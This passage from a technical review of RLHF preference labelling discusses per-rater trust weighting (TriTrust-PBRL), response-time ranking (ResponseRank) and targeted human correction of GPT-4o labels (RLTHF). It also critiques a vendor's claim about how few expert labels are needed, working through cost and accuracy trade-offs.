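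RLHF projects rarely have several labels for every pair. Hosseini and colleagues' method, TriTrust-PBRL, doesn't need them. It learns one reward model for everyone and a trust value α for each rater k:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(α_k · (r(A) − r(B))).

With α = 1 for everyone, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A rater with α near 0 has almost no influence on the rewards. A negative α reverses the rater's labels, so even labels from someone who consistently picks the worse answer become useful. Earlier factors for a rater's rationality or commitment usually could not go below zero, so at most they could remove the influence of such a rater's labels.

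Training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together. A rater's trust value, α, rises if the rater keeps choosing answers that the current reward model scores highly, and falls below zero if the rater keeps choosing the lower-scored answers. The labels alone can't show which raters are right, because flipping the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. TriTrust-PBRL starts with equal trust values and zero rewards, so the larger group of consistent raters determines which sign the rewards take.

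Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated raters. With three reliable raters and one who reversed every preference, the method recovered the correct direction in all 200 runs. When three of the four raters reversed their preferences, it got the direction wrong in all 200 runs and learned to invert the reliable rater's labels. In a simulated robot task with three reliable raters and one adversary, the method succeeded about 85% of the time, while the standard method with equal weights had a success rate near zero.

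Few real annotators reverse all their preferences, but a group of lay raters can share a mistake. If three of them prefer an answer that confidently gives the wrong dose of zinc and a pharmacist prefers the answer with the right dose, the pharmacist is the only reliable rater. On a dataset made up of such pairs, the method would reverse the pharmacist's labels. On a mixed dataset, it would trust the lay raters highly because of their labels on everyday questions, and it would trust them just as much on medical ones because each person has a single α.

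Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They propose using outside reference points to fix the direction and making trust values depend on context. A developer could supply the reference points with a small set of comparisons whose answers a specialist has verified. Hosseini and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues in which a rater's expertise can vary with the situation, so a pharmacist's labels could get more weight on questions about doses than on other topics. That method does not allow negative trust, and it uses a trusted set of comparisons to choose the final model.

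### Using response time to learn the strength of a preference

A rater's identity can also help interpret other signals, such as response time. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, but a fast reader isn't necessarily more certain than a slow one. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to compare response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one rater.

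Suppose a rater chooses A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank ranks the first choice above the second, and puts a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of the list. It then trains the reward model to make that ranking probable. If the model gives A a lead of 1.7 points over B and gives C a lead of 0.5 over D, the probability of the ranking is

e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.42.

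If the two leads are swapped, the probability falls to 0.17, although the model still predicts both choices correctly. The zero at the bottom also penalizes the model for scoring a rejected answer above the chosen one. When a group contains only one comparison, the method is identical to Bradley–Terry training, so a developer can mix labels with and without response times.

On synthetic data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match the Bradley–Terry model. On MultiPref, where real response times did not help, it used agreement among the four raters instead and needed about 30% fewer comparisons than the Bradley–Terry model to reach the same RewardBench 2 score. But measuring agreement takes four labels per comparison, so a developer starting from nothing would have to buy about 2.8 times as many labels. ResponseRank therefore offers a saving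 only to a developer who already has the extra labels or can find a cheaper way to estimate preference strength.

### The claim that experts need 6% to 7% as many labels

Vendors of expert labels argue that better raters save money because developers need far fewer of their labels. Claru, which sells expert annotation, says in *Why Crowdsourced RLHF Fails for Code and Math Models* that a developer needs only 6% to 7% as many preference pairs from experts as from crowd workers to train an equally good reward model. Claru cites a paper on a method called RLTHF.

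In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every comparison, then used human labels for 6% to 7% of them and kept the AI labels for the rest. They did not compare experts with crowd workers.

Xu and colleagues contributed a way to choose which comparisons people should label. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and sorted the comparisons by how strongly the reward model's scores agreed with each label. They kept the labels with the strongest agreement, reversed those with the strongest disagreement, and started the human labeling just above the reversed labels, where GPT-4o was also often wrong. They then trained a new reward model and repeated the process. They tested the method on Anthropic's chat data and OpenAI's summaries. The human labels for both the targeted corrections and the all-human condition came from those same datasets.

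The final test measured how often a language model trained with DPO on each set of labels beat the model it started from, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels | Anthropic's chat data | OpenAI's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels for random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels for selected comparisons | 58.1% | 62.3% |
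| Human labels for everything | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The second and third rows use the same number of human labels, so the third row's advantage comes from how Xu and colleagues selected and cleaned the data, not from the raters' qualifications. The paper supports Claru's figure only as the share of labels that must come from humans when an AI model supplies the rest.

Claru's prices would undermine its argument even if the figure were correct. Claru's *Expert RLHF Annotation for Code and Specialized Domains* says that 600 to 700 expert labels can replace 10,000 crowd labels, and it prices an expert label at about $100 and a crowd label at $0.02 to $0.09. The expert labels would therefore cost $60,000 to $70,000, and the crowd labels $200 to $900. Expert labels would save money only if each cost less than about 15 times as much as a crowd label, but at these prices each costs more than 1,000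 times as much. Claru's other page gives the price ratio as 50 to 100, which contradicts the prices listed there too.

Claru also estimates that repairing a model that has learned from bad labels costs $50,000 to $200,000 in computing per incident. At $200,000, spending $60,000 on expert labels would break even if it prevented an incident that had a 30% chance of happening. Claru gives no evidence of how often crowd labels cause such incidents.

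### When an expert label repays its price

An expert label is worth buying when it costs less than the crowd labels needed to replace it. The table assumes that experts are right 90% of the time and that errors within each group are independent.

| Crowd accuracy | Crowd labels on different pairs that equal one expert label | Crowd votes on one pair for a majority that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
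| 73% | 3 | 7 |
| 60% | 16 | About 40 |
| 55% | 64 | About 160 |
| 40% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The middle column applies to training data, where the reward model averages across labels, and the last column applies when each verdict has to be right, as in a test set.

The ratio of expert to crowd prices varies widely. The trained writers who judged literary excerpts earned roughly ten times as much per comparison as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, though the tasks were different. At that ratio, expert labels are worth their higher price for training if the crowd is right less than about 63% of the time, and for a test set if the crowd is right less than about 70% of the time. At Claru's prices of $100 for an expert label and $0.09 for a crowd label, expert labels are worth it for training only if the crowd is right less than about 51% of the time.

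Average accuracy can hide the comparisons where expert labels matter most. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons to label, at 75 cents per crowd label and $10 per expert label. The crowd is right 80% of the time on 9,000 of them and 40% of the time on the other 1,000, which are about medicine. The crowd's average accuracy is 76%, so spending $100,000 on expert labels for every comparison looks wasteful. Using experts only for the medical comparisons costs $16,750 in total and replaces the labels that more crowd votes would make worse.

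The developer still has to find those 1,000 comparisons. Xu and colleagues' method flags labels that contradict the reward model, which works for scattered mistakes. If the first labels consistently favor confident wrong answers, the reward model will learn to favor such answers too, and the method will keep those labels as the ones most likely to be right. Sorting the prompts by subject before labeling would catch the medical questions regardless of what the reward model had learned.
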